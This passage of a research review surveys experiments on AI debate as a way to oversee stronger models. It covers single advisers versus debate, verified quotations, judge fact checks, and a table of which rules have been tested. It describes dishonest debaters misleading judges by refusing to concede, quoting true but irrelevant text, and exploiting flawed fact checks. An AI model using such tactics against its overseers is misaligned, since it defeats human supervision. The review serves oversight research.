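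The rule also leaves the judge with little to decide. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, right or wrong. Most of the remaining errors are therefore shared mistakes that the judge accepts, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. The study assumes that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith. A dishonest expert could refuse to change its answer until the honest one gave in, and the judge would approve the result. The experiment supports letting competent, cooperative models concede, but it does not test the rule against an opponent trying to win.

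### Verified quotations and one adviser against two

Earlier experiments mostly hid the evidence from the judge. On the QuALITY reading test, the judge relied on quotations that software had matched to the hidden passage. In two experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with a single adviser. According to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue. Human judges were more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors with one adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

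A second experiment with human judges, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had a similar result. The judges assessed claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser.

These comparisons vary the number of advisers, so they don't show what the verified quotations contributed. Verification proves that the quoted words appear in the source, but a dishonest debater can still quote a true but irrelevant sentence. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found an advantage for debate when judges couldn't read the passage. As Elasky and colleagues point out, the advantage shrinks when judges can read it, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the right sentences.

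*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, using AI judges. Debate still beat a single adviser assigned a side at random, but when no information was hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly. When the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than with one adviser.

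The 2026 results change this picture. Debate can help a judge who sees the whole task, provided that the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Forcing an adviser to defend a falsehood half the time also no longer explains all of debate's advantage, because Elasky's proponents chose the answers they defended.

### Questions and fact checks by the judge

Letting the judge ask the debaters questions has made little measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary runs with a Qwen model and then dropped the option. They say their finding agrees with the results of Khan and colleagues.

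Independent fact checks can do harm. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports debates about three invented continents, each described on one page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions, one arguing honestly and the other dishonestly. The judge could not see the descriptions but could ask another model whether they supported a particular statement.

| Share of debates the dishonest side won | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
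|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Most of the larger judge's errors came from true statements that appeared to fail their checks. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute." The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute. The checking model should have answered that the text did not address this, but it answered no, and the judge ruled against the honest side. Better checking would prevent many of these errors.

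The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's argument. Verified quotations can mislead judges in the same way. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so it is weak evidence that more checks solve the problem.

### Which rules have a controlled test

For most rules that researchers have compared directly, a limited search found results from AI judges only.

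| Rule | Judges in the comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A second adviser who may oppose the first | People and AI | Helped people in three experiments; mixed for AI |
| Judging each step of an argument separately | People | More accurate than judging the main claim alone in Ought's experiment |
| Rebuttals after the first critique | AI | No gain for Elasky and colleagues; mixed results in training and in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests |
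| Experts may change sides | AI | Helped the weakest judges |
| A few fact checks by the judge | AI | More wins for the dishonest side |
| Word limits on critiques | AI | Similar accuracy at every limit in DeepMind's main training runs |

Evidence on questions from the judge is harder to interpret, because Elasky and colleagues used AI judges in their preliminary runs but do not say who judged in the earlier result they summarize.

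Ought's test covers only part of what recursion requires, because no opponent chose which step to dispute next. The 2019 physics debates used recursion with human judges, and Guan and Hou ran a version of prover-estimator debate with AI judges. Neither team published a comparison of debates with and without the rule.

Brief searches found no controlled test of cross-examination of saved copies with either kind of judge. The experiments above did not vary fees for continuing, full write-outs or the objection that an argument is too fragile. Tests of those rules may exist elsewhere.
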